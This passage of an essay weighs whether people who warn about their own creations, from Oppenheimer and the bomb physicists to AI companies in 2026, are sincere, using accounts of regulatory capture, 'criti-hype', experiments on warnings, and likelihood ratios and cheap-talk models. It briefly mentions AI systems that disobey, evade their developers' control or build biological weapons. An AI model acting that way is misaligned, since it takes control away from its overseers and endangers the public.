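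Dyson wrote in *Disturbing the Universe* (1979) that the physicists' sin was not only building the bomb but having the time of their lives doing it. That fits the mixed feelings Jeffries Wyman noticed in Oppenheimer.

Isidor Rabi, a physicist who advised Los Alamos without joining its staff, said that the bomb "treated humans as matter". Almost forty years after Trinity, he spoke harshly about Los Alamos in a film made for the laboratory's anniversary, and Ulam, disappointed, complained to Rhodes about it. Rabi was only a consultant, and it is hard to see what credit he could have gained by condemning the bomb.

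Rabi was also Oppenheimer's friend, and he thought Oppenheimer was acting. "He lived a charade, and you went along with it," he said, as quoted in the Atomic Photographers Guild's *Robert Julius Oppenheimer*. Rabi enjoyed the performance. He thought Oppenheimer put it on because he wanted every experience and could not decide who he was. Oppenheimer came close to agreeing in 1954, when, according to Distillations, he testified that he had very little sense of self. Although Rabi thought Oppenheimer was acting, he shared his horror at the weapon.

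Others said they felt no guilt. Lawrence reportedly replied that physics had never caused him to know sin. In a 1954 article about Oppenheimer's security case, Time noted that most generals felt a moral responsibility about war but did not feel it as "a sense of sin". According to Thorpe, the historian Silvan Schweber preferred Bethe's steadier conscience and thought Oppenheimer "too fractured an individual" for the dilemmas he faced.

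Colleagues like Wilson felt guilty, which makes it more likely, though perhaps only slightly, that Oppenheimer's guilt was real. The physicists had worked and eaten together and read the same magazines, so some of them may have learned from Oppenheimer how to talk about what they had done.

### Four ways to explain the guilt

Oppenheimer may have wanted credit, or he may have been sorry, or campaigning for international control of atomic energy. He may also have talked that way about everything, and journalists printed the most dramatic parts. These explanations overlap, but we would expect him to behave differently under each.

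In 1964 Oppenheimer was furious when the German playwright Heinar Kipphardt portrayed him as the bomb's tormented author. Kipphardt's play used the transcript of the 1954 hearing and ended with an invented speech in which Oppenheimer regretted having done the work of the military. Oppenheimer threatened to sue. He told Kipphardt that at a conference in Geneva that September someone had asked him whether he would do the same again, and he had said yes. A voice in the audience called out, "Even after Hiroshima?" and he said yes again. If he wanted credit, he should have welcomed Kipphardt's portrayal, because, as Thorpe points out, his status after the war came largely from the public's association of him with the bomb, and every profession of guilt strengthened that association.

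He passed up another opportunity in 1960, when reporters in Tokyo asked whether he felt remorse. He answered that he did not regret his part in the bomb's technical success. "It isn't that I don't feel bad," he said. "It is that I don't feel worse tonight than I did last night." He asked them to write instead about science and culture, and he did not visit Hiroshima. Thorpe's explanation is that Oppenheimer also wanted to speak for pure science, which required some distance from the bomb, so he alternately embraced and disowned it. That may be right, but if both count as signs of the same ambition, it is hard to imagine what evidence would count against that ambition.

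These answers also fit badly with sincere remorse, at least if remorse means wishing he had acted differently. Oppenheimer said in private letters, as he did in public, that he had no regrets. In 1966 his former student David Bohm, disturbed by a television programme in which Oppenheimer seemed to express guilt, wrote to him that such feelings were a waste of the life he had left. Oppenheimer replied that he had never expressed regret for what he did at Los Alamos. In a more intimate draft, which he did not send, he added that his feelings about guilt "have always had to do with the present".

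That odd phrase may be accurate. At a small private conference in 1963, Oppenheimer said that almost everything he did, from writing a physics paper to reading a book or loving someone, had aroused in him "a very great sense of revulsion and of wrong". He seems to have felt guilty about nearly everything, including the bomb, but listeners who knew him only as the bomb's maker would naturally suppose that the bomb was the cause. His discomfort was probably genuine, but we can infer little from it about how he judged the decision to build the bomb, and less about how dangerous he thought the bomb was.

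The third explanation, the campaign, best fits 1945 and 1946. Many Manhattan Project scientists were then arguing that the bomb had made war obsolete, and Oppenheimer had more authority than any of them. He made his remark to Truman about blood during a visit to press for international control. In 1946 he played the leading part in drafting the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which proposed to put atomic energy under the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States presented, the Baruch Plan, and Thorpe suspects that American diplomats intended it to be rejected. A man campaigning for international control has some reason to make the danger sound as large as possible, so this explanation bears directly on the question of exaggeration. It does not account for much of what Oppenheimer said afterwards. By the time he gave the "known sin" lecture in late 1947, the plan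 had stalled, and the lecture played down what scientists could usefully do about the bomb.

He was also little help to other people's campaigns. In March 1955, when the Eisenhower administration was threatening to use atomic bombs if China attacked two islands in the Taiwan Strait, the chairman of the Twentieth Century Fund, a foundation, proposed a public petition against the risk. According to David Lilienthal's diary, Oppenheimer agreed with the statement but would not sign it, because of the fuss his name would cause. He then objected to several of its implications, including that war over the islands was necessarily worse than peace and that armies could never confine atomic bombs to a limited military use. By the end, so little of the statement's criticism was left that the group issued nothing. Fear for what remained of his reputation doesn't explain these objections, though it might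 explain his refusal to sign.

Some of Oppenheimer's colleagues disliked the way he talked. He had written poetry as a young man, and he named the Trinity test after a sonnet by John Donne. Ulam thought Oppenheimer's lectures for general audiences contained too much "phraseology". He said one might have suspected it was there to "snow people", though he doubted that this was quite fair. According to the summary in Nuclear Museum's *Stanislaus Ulam’s Interview (1979)*, he and some other scientists found Oppenheimer's wordiness pompous. Sherwin told Ulam a story of Segrè's about a seminar at which Fermi could follow nothing until the last sentence, when Oppenheimer announced that this was Fermi's own theory. Lay audiences, however, enjoyed Oppenheimer's style. Times Higher Education's *An embrace that cracked a noble heart* reports that after one of his BBC radio lectures in 1953, a listener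 wrote to praise his voice, "so full of the effect of wisdom and consciousness of the Infinite".

Oppenheimer spoke dramatically about harmless subjects as well as terrible ones, as we would expect if this was a habit. Journalists and playwrights then made his words more dramatic, as Time did when it printed his remark about sin without the teasing that came before it. Together, these explain why a few of his sentences became so famous, but not why he chose images of sin and blood, or why he spoke of blood in a private meeting with the president, with no press present.

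The evidence best supports the view that Oppenheimer was both uneasy about the bomb and proud of it. He spoke about both feelings in a style that irritated plain speakers, and the press repeated only the guilt. His reputation gained from this whether or not he intended it to. Von Neumann described this effect well in his joke, but he inferred a motive from it without enough evidence. Ulam made a similar inference about Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb, but later withdrew it.

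### A warning that came before a fall

Oppenheimer's clearest warning about a weapon was secret. After the Soviet test of 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which he chaired, whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb. *The Tragedy Of J. Robert Oppenheimer* records that the committee voted unanimously against a crash programme. Its report, dated October 30, came with two statements of opinion. In one, six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide and that nobody should ever produce it. In the other, which was stronger, Fermi and Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light".

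This report counts against the view that Oppenheimer used moral language to get attention. The commission kept it classified until March 1954, so until then the public could not admire him for it. Two other men signed the strongest words in it. One was Fermi, whom Ulam praised above all for doing things in a simple and natural way. The committee also recommended more effort on ordinary atomic bombs, including some for the battlefield, so its members did not object to every nuclear weapon.

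Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. A year later Ulam and Teller found a design likely to work, and Oppenheimer stopped resisting. He later explained that the new scheme was "technically sweet", and that when scientists see something like that they go ahead and do it. A sceptic can fairly ask how firmly he had believed that nobody should ever produce the weapon. His defenders can answer that the president had already decided, and the 1949 objections had been partly about a design that looked unlikely to work.

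In December 1953 the commission punished Oppenheimer by suspending his security clearance. He could have resigned quietly as a consultant, but he chose to contest the suspension. Over several weeks in April and May 1954, a three-man board questioned him and dozens of witnesses, then voted two to one against restoring the clearance. In June the commissioners agreed, with only the physicist Henry Smyth dissenting, and Oppenheimer never worked on government secrets again.

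Oppenheimer warned against the hydrogen bomb and later lost his position. The loss would be evidence of his sincerity only if he had expected it when he spoke. In October 1949 he was the most influential scientific adviser in the country. He was giving confidential advice that the government had asked for, and every member present agreed with him. He had little reason to expect that this would end his career more than four years later, under a different president and with Senator Joseph McCarthy hunting Communists. He did know he might lose when he decided to fight in 1953, but that decision is evidence of how much he cared about clearing his name rather than of what he had believed about the hydrogen bomb four years before.

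The board also had to consider Oppenheimer's Communist ties and his lies to security officers. In the 1930s and early 1940s he had given money to Communist causes and had many Communist friends, and he told an Army security officer that he had probably "belonged to nearly every fellow-traveling organization on the West Coast". The New York Review of Books notes that the FBI watched him and tapped his phones for a dozen years without ever proving that he had joined the party. Worse for him, he had lied to security officers during the war about an approach from someone seeking information for the Soviet Union, and his false story had drawn in his friend Haakon Chevalier. He said at the hearing that he had lied because he was "an idiot". The board did question his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb, but the commission's majority said that they gave no weight to his opinions on it and based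 their decision on his character and associations. Even if that explanation was incomplete, his record made him far easier to remove than the other scientists who had signed the same report. Rabi, who signed the stronger statement, remained a government adviser.

Oppenheimer's manner may have contributed to his humiliation. The Los Angeles Times' *Will the real Oppenheimer please stand up?* reviews a biography that counts his naivety and arrogance among the causes.

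The loss even benefited Oppenheimer. Ulam told Sherwin that Teller had done himself "tremendous harm" by testifying against Oppenheimer, because after the event "martyrs are always right". Almost everybody Ulam met on his return from Europe thought the hearing had been idiotic. In December 1963 President Johnson presented Oppenheimer with the commission's own Fermi Award. Oppenheimer could not have planned any of this, but it is a reason to be careful with stories that treat a warner's suffering as proof of his honesty, since people who hear them years later have usually heard the martyr's version.

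Von Neumann testified in Oppenheimer's favour at the hearing. By Ulam's account, he didn't especially like Oppenheimer, and he had disagreed with him about the hydrogen bomb, but Ulam thought his testimony "tremendously objective and correct". His joke about guilt did not mean that he thought Oppenheimer couldn't be trusted with secrets.

### What the joke leaves out

Von Neumann himself thought the danger was real. In his essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in *Fortune* magazine in June 1955, he argued that the earth had become too small for its technology. New inventions had always acted faster and over larger areas than old ones, and for a long time there had been room for them to spread, but now they were reaching the limits of the planet's size. A nuclear war could reach everyone, and he expected other inventions, including deliberate control of the climate, to bring even worse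 possibilities. He did not think that banning particular technologies would work, because useful and harmful techniques were too closely connected. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He put his hope in patience, flexibility and day-to-day judgement.

By then von Neumann was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the body that had revoked Oppenheimer's clearance. He was also a pioneer of weather forecasting by computer, and according to Ulam's memoir, he and Teller talked about changing the weather when they were at a 1946 conference on the hydrogen bomb. In his essay he told readers of a business magazine that his own fields of work could ruin the world, and he differed from Oppenheimer mainly in not apologising. An unkind reader could therefore accuse him of claiming credit, as he had accused others who professed guilt.

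The colleagues' comments are decent evidence that Oppenheimer enjoyed playing a tragic part, and weaker evidence that he claimed more than his share of the credit. They contain almost nothing about whether he exaggerated the danger.

At least once, Oppenheimer complained that other people were assuming too much about the danger. In 1957 the philosopher Bertrand Russell invited him to the first Pugwash conference, a meeting of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Oppenheimer declined. He objected in particular to a phrase in the agenda about the hazards of continuing to develop nuclear weapons, because he thought it "prejudges where the greatest hazards lie". Russell replied that he couldn't understand the objection, since surely Oppenheimer would not deny that there were hazards.

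## What a maker can gain by warning, and what it can lose

Von Neumann thought that physicists professed guilt to get credit for the bomb. A company that warns about its own product might want to attract customers or investors, get convenient laws, or keep the public too worried about the future to ask about the present. Critics often treat these motives as one. In April 2026 Anthropic said that a new model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous for general release, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by the firms they govern. *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision,’* (Small, 2026) explains the charge as "using safety warnings as a marketing strategy". That is a different charge, because marketing works if buyers think the product is powerful, while capture works only if legislators pass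 particular rules. A firm could easily succeed at one without the other.

### Danger as a sign of power

The marketing theory's usual name, criti-hype, comes from *You're Doing It Wrong*, a 2021 essay by Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a phrase quoted in Jacobin. The introduction to Vice's interview with him, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, lists social media, biogenetics and AI among the technologies that attract it. Vinsel was complaining about critics who believe everything a company claims about its product, add only that the results will be terrible, and so advertise the product for free.

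Emotion recognition is a clear case, because the product may not work. Companies sell software that supposedly reads people's feelings, and *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) describes Senator Jeff Merkley's worry that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. A law based on that worry might keep the software away from protests but leave employers and police free to use it elsewhere. It would also support the sellers' claim that the software can tell what people feel. The journalist Joseph Bernstein, quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, made a similar point about Facebook, arguing that alarm over online disinformation "supports Facebook's sales pitch". Facebook's customers are advertisers, who may expect a site that can swing a referendum to be good at selling their products too.

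By 2026 writers were also applying the word "criti-hype" to makers. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This accusation is more serious because the critics Vinsel described may gain nothing from their mistake. Serazio explains how such warnings might promote AI. Companies that have taken enormous sums from investors need to be selling something enormously powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. If AI can end civilization, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". In Jacobin, Richard Seymour makes the same argument about investment, although he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say.

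People don't always infer power from danger, however. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy paper warning that its F-150 pickup trucks may burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. Nobody would conclude from this that the F-150 is good at towing. A warning makes a product sound capable only when it describes a harm that takes skill, such as breaking into a power grid, rather than a defect, such as catching fire. For the warning to help sell the product, the buyer must also believe that the same skill will be useful at work and that the product will follow instructions. That last belief is awkward for AI companies, because the catastrophe they describe usually begins with a system that disobeys.

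If firms were using danger to sell their products, we would expect them to put their warnings where customers look, and to talk more about dangers that make the products seem powerful than about embarrassing failures. Serazio's own study of more than seventy AI commercials partly tests this. He found themes such as efficiency and "entrepreneurial empowerment", and the commercials he describes promote AI for organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter or handling a eulogy. So when AI companies pay to reach ordinary consumers, they seem to promise convenience. The warnings may still be meant for other people. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) suggests that alarming talk that puts off the public may appeal to investors and large corporate buyers.

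The usual evidence that warnings attract investors is that the investment came after the warnings. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observes that companies like Anthropic warn of disaster "and then rake in tens of billions of dollars". These companies did raise money after warning, but they also released better products over the same period. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. To separate the two explanations, a critic would have to compare firms that warn with similar firms that don't.

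### Experiments on warnings

In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) tested whether a warning can make people want a product more. They showed Israeli consumers advertisements with or without a warning about side effects. In the first experiment, 71 smokers saw an advertisement for a new cigarette brand and could order packs at $2 each. Half were told that the packs would arrive within 24 hours, and half in three months. In another, 74 women could buy an artificial sweetener either right after seeing the advertisement or two weeks later. In a third, 76 men rated a hair-loss medication either immediately or after two weeks.

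| Product and measure | Timing | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, packs ordered | Delivery within 24 hours | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Cigarettes, packs ordered | Delivery in three months | 5.16 | 0.87 |
| Sweetener, packages ordered | Immediately after the advertisement | 0.33 | 5.50 |
| Sweetener, packages ordered | Two weeks later | 2.92 | 0.80 |
| Hair-loss medication, rating out of 7 | Immediately after the advertisement | 3.17 | 4.29 |
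| Hair-loss medication, rating out of 7 | Two weeks later | 4.94 | 3.35 |

The warning put people off at first but attracted them later. Steinhart and colleagues argue that people thinking about something distant in time keep the gist but lose the details, so the side effects fade while the impression of frankness remains. The hair-loss ratings support this. Men who had seen the warning at first trusted the advertisement no more than the others did, but two weeks later they rated its trustworthiness at 4.88 out of 7, compared with 3.35 among the others. A smaller experiment with 34 men and an erectile-dysfunction drug found the same pattern for a launch a year away. Twenty-three marketing professors who looked at the cigarette advertisement predicted the opposite.

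The experiments were small and their results erratic. The average of 5.16 packs had a standard deviation of 7.38, so a few smokers with large orders could have produced much of the difference, and several of the comparisons barely reached statistical significance. Even if the effect is real, it came from trust, not from a belief that a cigarette must be good because it causes cancer. The experiments therefore support a different account of what an AI company might gain, in which warning about a distant catastrophe makes the company seem honest about everything else. They don't show whether a voluntary warning works better than a compulsory one. Steinhart and colleagues tried to test this in pilot studies, but most participants didn't believe that any company had warned them voluntarily.

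Experiments on AI come closer to testing whether people infer power from danger. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

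So warnings probably do make AI seem more powerful, at least at causing disasters. The effect is modest, and the question mixed power with probability by asking how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. The ratings also don't measure whether people would buy AI, and someone who thinks it could end the world may not want to pay for it.

### Rules that suit the firm

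In 1971 the economist George Stigler wrote that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A ProMarket essay marking the article's fiftieth anniversary calls this line an overclaim. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which even rules that make people safer can reduce competition, because large firms can afford the paperwork. Established drug companies find it easier than small ones to prove to the US Food and Drug Administration that a drug works, and many small banks closed after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 imposed costly rules meant to make banking safer.

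Bruce Yandle explained how such rules find support in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). After joining a government council in 1976, he was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He illustrated his explanation with the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists' genuine concern gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also enriched the bootleggers.

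The bootleggers gained because the law hurt the bars and left the bootleggers alone, which people tend to forget. To profit the same way, an AI company needs a rule that hurts its rivals more than it hurts the company. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes the popular version of the theory, which he rejects: if AI is unsafe, perhaps only a few big companies with political connections can be trusted with it, and everyone else should be banned. If a firm wanted this, it should lobby for expensive licences, or for tests that it can pass and newcomers can't afford.

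In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the companies and their models, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

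Safety advocates disliked Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. He thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than under current law, and feared it would prevent stronger laws later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that some advocates were "viscerally angry" and that the company promised changes. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and answers that a company's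 opening draft shows what it is willing to settle for.

This episode fits the bootlegger theory less well than it seems to. A company that wanted to shut out competitors would be expected to draft a strict bill, with licences and high compliance costs, but critics complained that this one was too light. The draft looks more like an attempt to replace several state laws, some of which might be stricter, with one mild national law. That would benefit Anthropic, but it would also benefit OpenAI and Google. Hashim read the draft as putting business interests ahead of safety. It could also be a compromise that Anthropic thought Congress would pass, and we can't tell which from the text alone. On either reading, it is hard to believe that the purpose of the warnings was to get this bill, because a company that wanted light regulation could more easily have told Congress that AI was safe.

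### Attention drawn away from present harms

Alexander describes another theory, that newspaper coverage of extinction leaves less space for plagiarism or water use. A company gains this way only if people's concern is limited and the present harms are worse for the company than the future ones. If concern is limited, hearing about extinction should make people care less about biased decisions, misinformation or lost jobs.

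Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this prediction, and it mostly failed. All groups, including the one that read about extinction, thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than to threaten humanity. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI could cause present harms. In the second, they lowered people's ratings of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 points out of 10, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Concern about one danger doesn't seem to reduce concern about another, though reading five headlines once is not much like living through years of coverage.

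Distraction might still happen in institutions, because committees can hold only so many hearings and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but says they leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives a reason to care about institutions in particular. Americans tell pollsters they want strong rules for AI but rank it low among the country's problems, and on issues like that, elites and institutions influence policy more than the public does.

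The same paper tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Extinction was the worst theme for getting people to act, and jobs and children were the best. A cynical company might therefore prefer the public to worry about extinction, because that worry would produce fewer angry voters. A critic would need something like an internal memo to show that a company had reasoned this way. A company using extinction as a decoy would want its staff to talk about it, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds signs of a different policy. It argues that companies have recently shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, and that agreements at OpenAI seem to have restricted discussion of harms of every kind.

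### Money, influence, staff and moral standing

Some of the money behind AI came from people who already feared it. Seymour cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which describes how Elon Musk, an early investor in OpenAI, kept warning that AI could make humanity extinct. Such fears helped justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. In this case fear did help to raise money, but the warnings came from the investor.

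Seymour thinks the danger also gives people a reason to keep building something with a 10 percent chance of killing everybody. "The risk is the justification," he writes. The argument is that if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will, which gives a company both moral standing and a reason to go faster. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, used a version of this argument, according to Axios. He said that unless AI supported the military, it would be very hard to explain to Americans why they should accept the risk to their society. The argument persuades only people who believe that somebody else would build the technology anyway and that this company would handle it better. Edward Teller's warnings about the Soviet Union relied on the same two beliefs.

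Warnings can also bring influence. According to Hashim, Anthropic has long maintained that being a leading AI company gives it a say in Washington, where it can argue for policies that match the danger. A reputation for candour presumably helps, but a company can lose that reputation. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes the firm as on the defensive after years of being seen as the company that promoted safety.

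Talk of danger may also help with hiring, since people who are worried about AI want to work on the problem. In a July 2017 podcast interview, which Alexander quotes, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, said its safety team consisted of himself and one colleague, with a third person about to join, and that they were trying to expand it. But a company that hires people because they are afraid may later have to deal with their fear. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company faced a week of headlines about the end of the world.

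Some evidence suggests that executives didn't always see safety as good business. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed that the company form a coalition of AI laboratories, which might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. He later told the New Yorker, in a passage Alexander reprints, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win. This is Hedley's memory of an argument that his side often lost. But if warning about an arms race had been an obvious way to raise money, Brockman probably wouldn't have needed to ask how to raise it.

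### What a warning can cost

Steinhart and colleagues note that listing a product's side effects helps protect a company from liability, since customers who read the label have presumably accepted the risk. That protection doesn't extend easily to a catastrophe, because most of the victims would never have bought the product or accepted its risks. A company that has publicly predicted a harm may also find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it.

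A warning also gives opponents an argument for a ban, and Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes that argument. The article doesn't depend on the companies being right about extinction, because it questions why private firms should have such power over the future at all. A company that tells people its product might kill them can hope they will ask it to be careful, but they may ask it to close instead.

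Warnings may also frighten off corporate customers. The State of AI, a site that covers the industry, points out that procurement officers mainly want to avoid being fired "for choosing a reckless vendor". It also repeats Newport's report that some investors have privately asked founders to stop terrifying potential customers. This is weak evidence, because the investors are anonymous and the story is second-hand. But the marketing theory predicts the opposite, since the frightening talk is supposed to impress investors.

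Warning can also make the public hostile. Capital Brief describes founders who repeatedly told people that AI could replace them "or worse" and now seem baffled that people believed them. Sam Altman has acknowledged that AI is unpopular, according to Axios. It is hard to say how much of the hostility comes from warnings about extinction, since people have other reasons to dislike AI, including fear for their jobs.

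Repeated warnings also lose their effect. Jones accepts that a rogue AI might build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. But he complains that after years of round numbers and predictions of imminent catastrophe, he can no longer tell whether a company raising a new alarm has found a danger or is preparing to list its shares. If other people feel the same way, a company that exaggerates now will find it harder to get people to listen when it has something specific to report.

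### When alarm pays and when reassurance does

The tobacco companies had good commercial reasons to reassure people, because their product was already on sale and the customers it harmed might sue. Kayser-Bril gives a more recent example from the technology industry. When a lawsuit accused Meta and YouTube of designing addictive systems, their experts argued, much as cigarette makers used to, that the evidence was too weak to blame the products. Other executives in the technology industry were meanwhile warning about extinction.

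These cases suggest that a firm benefits from reassuring people when the harm has already happened and lawyers can trace it to that firm, or when customers can easily switch to something safer. Warning is less risky when the harm lies in the future and would come from the whole industry, because nobody can sue over it yet and no single brand takes the blame. It is most useful to a firm that is asking for large sums based on what its product will become, or that can present itself as more careful than a reckless rival. AI companies have been in this position for much of their history. They can also warn and reassure at the same time, by publishing an essay on the dangers of superintelligence while advertising their products for everyday uses such as a book club.

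As a company comes to depend more on sales and less on hopes, the balance should shift towards reassurance. The State of AI predicts that companies will stop warning of apocalypse and talk about reliability instead before they sell shares to the public. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares in the autumn of 2026, and Alexander, writing that October, found their warnings more dire than before. Investors may respond better to frightening warnings than The State of AI supposes, or the people giving the warnings may not have been choosing their words by what would sell.

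## How much a self-interested warning should change your mind

A listener often can't tell whether a company warns of a danger because it is frightened or because fear helps to sell its product. The listener can still estimate the warning's worth by asking how likely the company was to give it if the danger is real, and how likely if it isn't. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 8 means the company was eight times as likely to warn about a real danger as about an imaginary one. A ratio of 1 means it was equally likely to warn either way, so the listener has learned nothing about the danger.

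### One warning from three speakers

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new technology is dangerous. Out of a thousand such technologies, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. Suppose also that an expert with nothing to gain warns about 80% of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones. She gives 80 correct warnings and 90 false alarms. Since 80 of her 170 warnings are correct, a listener who hears one should raise the estimate from 10% to 47%.

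A second speaker gains from alarm. He warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't, which makes 90 correct warnings and 540 false alarms in 1,000 cases. His warning raises the estimate from 10% to only 14%. A third speaker warns about everything, so his warning leaves the estimate at 10%.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
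|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 47% | 2% |
| Interested | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Warns regardless | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | Never silent |

This calculation is quickest in odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by the interested speaker's ratio of 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 9, or about 14%.

The interested speaker catches more of the real dangers than the disinterested expert does. His warning is weak evidence because he gives so many false alarms, but it never lowers the estimate below 10%, where it stood before he spoke. A listener who concludes that the technology must be safe because the speaker profits from calling it dangerous commits the genetic fallacy.

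The speaker's silence matters too. He keeps quiet about 10 dangerous technologies and 360 safe ones, so if he says nothing, the listener's estimate should fall to about 3%. This fall has to balance the rise after a warning, because the average estimate over all thousand cases must still be 10%. Someone who would be reassured by a company's silence therefore can't consistently dismiss its warnings as worthless.

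All these probabilities are invented, and in a real case the hard one to estimate is the 0.6, the chance that this speaker would warn about something safe. Critics who call AI warnings hype are in effect claiming that this number is high. They may be right, but showing that a company would gain from warning doesn't show how often it would warn about something safe.

Suppose a listener doesn't know whether a speaker is the disinterested expert or the interested one, and thinks each equally likely. A warning then raises the chance of danger to 21%. It also raises the chance that the speaker has an interest from 50% to 79%, because interested speakers give most of the warnings. So it is reasonable to be somewhat suspicious of someone who warns of catastrophe, even before looking into their finances. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The bi-directional relationship between source characteristics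 and message content*, studied this kind of inference, in which people judge a message by its source and the source by its message.

The number of speakers can also mislead. If ten self-interested speakers each judged the matter separately, their warnings would together raise the estimate from 10% to 87%, but if nine of them were repeating the tenth, the estimate would rise only to 14%, as it would after a single warning. Colleagues at one company usually fall somewhere in between, since they see the same test results, own the same shares and talk to each other.

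A warning should make people less worried only if real danger makes companies less likely to give one. Suppose companies with dangerous products warn only 30% of the time, because their lawyers advise silence, while companies with harmless products boast of danger 60% of the time. A warning is then half as likely if the product is dangerous, so it lowers the estimated chance of danger from 10% to about 5%. Something similar may happen in politics, where bad news about a candidate sometimes strengthens a supporter's good opinion. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes conditions under which a rational voter would react this way. To use this argument against a maker's warning, a critic would have to show that real danger makes companies less willing to speak, and a profit motive alone doesn't show that.

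### What a biased speaker can still get across

Real companies also choose how alarming to sound. Crawford and Sobel analysed that choice for cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a speaker who knows the facts sends a message to a listener, who then takes an action that affects them both. The listener knows exactly how the speaker's wishes differ from his own.

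Suppose a danger's size is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants a response that matches the danger, while the speaker wants one 0.1 higher. Each is worse off the further the response is from the one they want.

The speaker can't just report the number. If the listener believed exact figures, a speaker who knew that the danger was 0.4 would say 0.5. A listener who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the speaker would add 0.2, and so on until the figures meant nothing. But the words "low" and "high" can still inform him, if "low" means below 0.3 and "high" means anything above it. The listener answers "low" with 0.15, the middle of that range, and "high" with 0.65. A speaker who knows that the danger is 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two answers, so she doesn't mind which word she uses. Below 0.3 she prefers the answer to "low",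 and above 0.3 she prefers the answer to "high", so she has no reason to lie.

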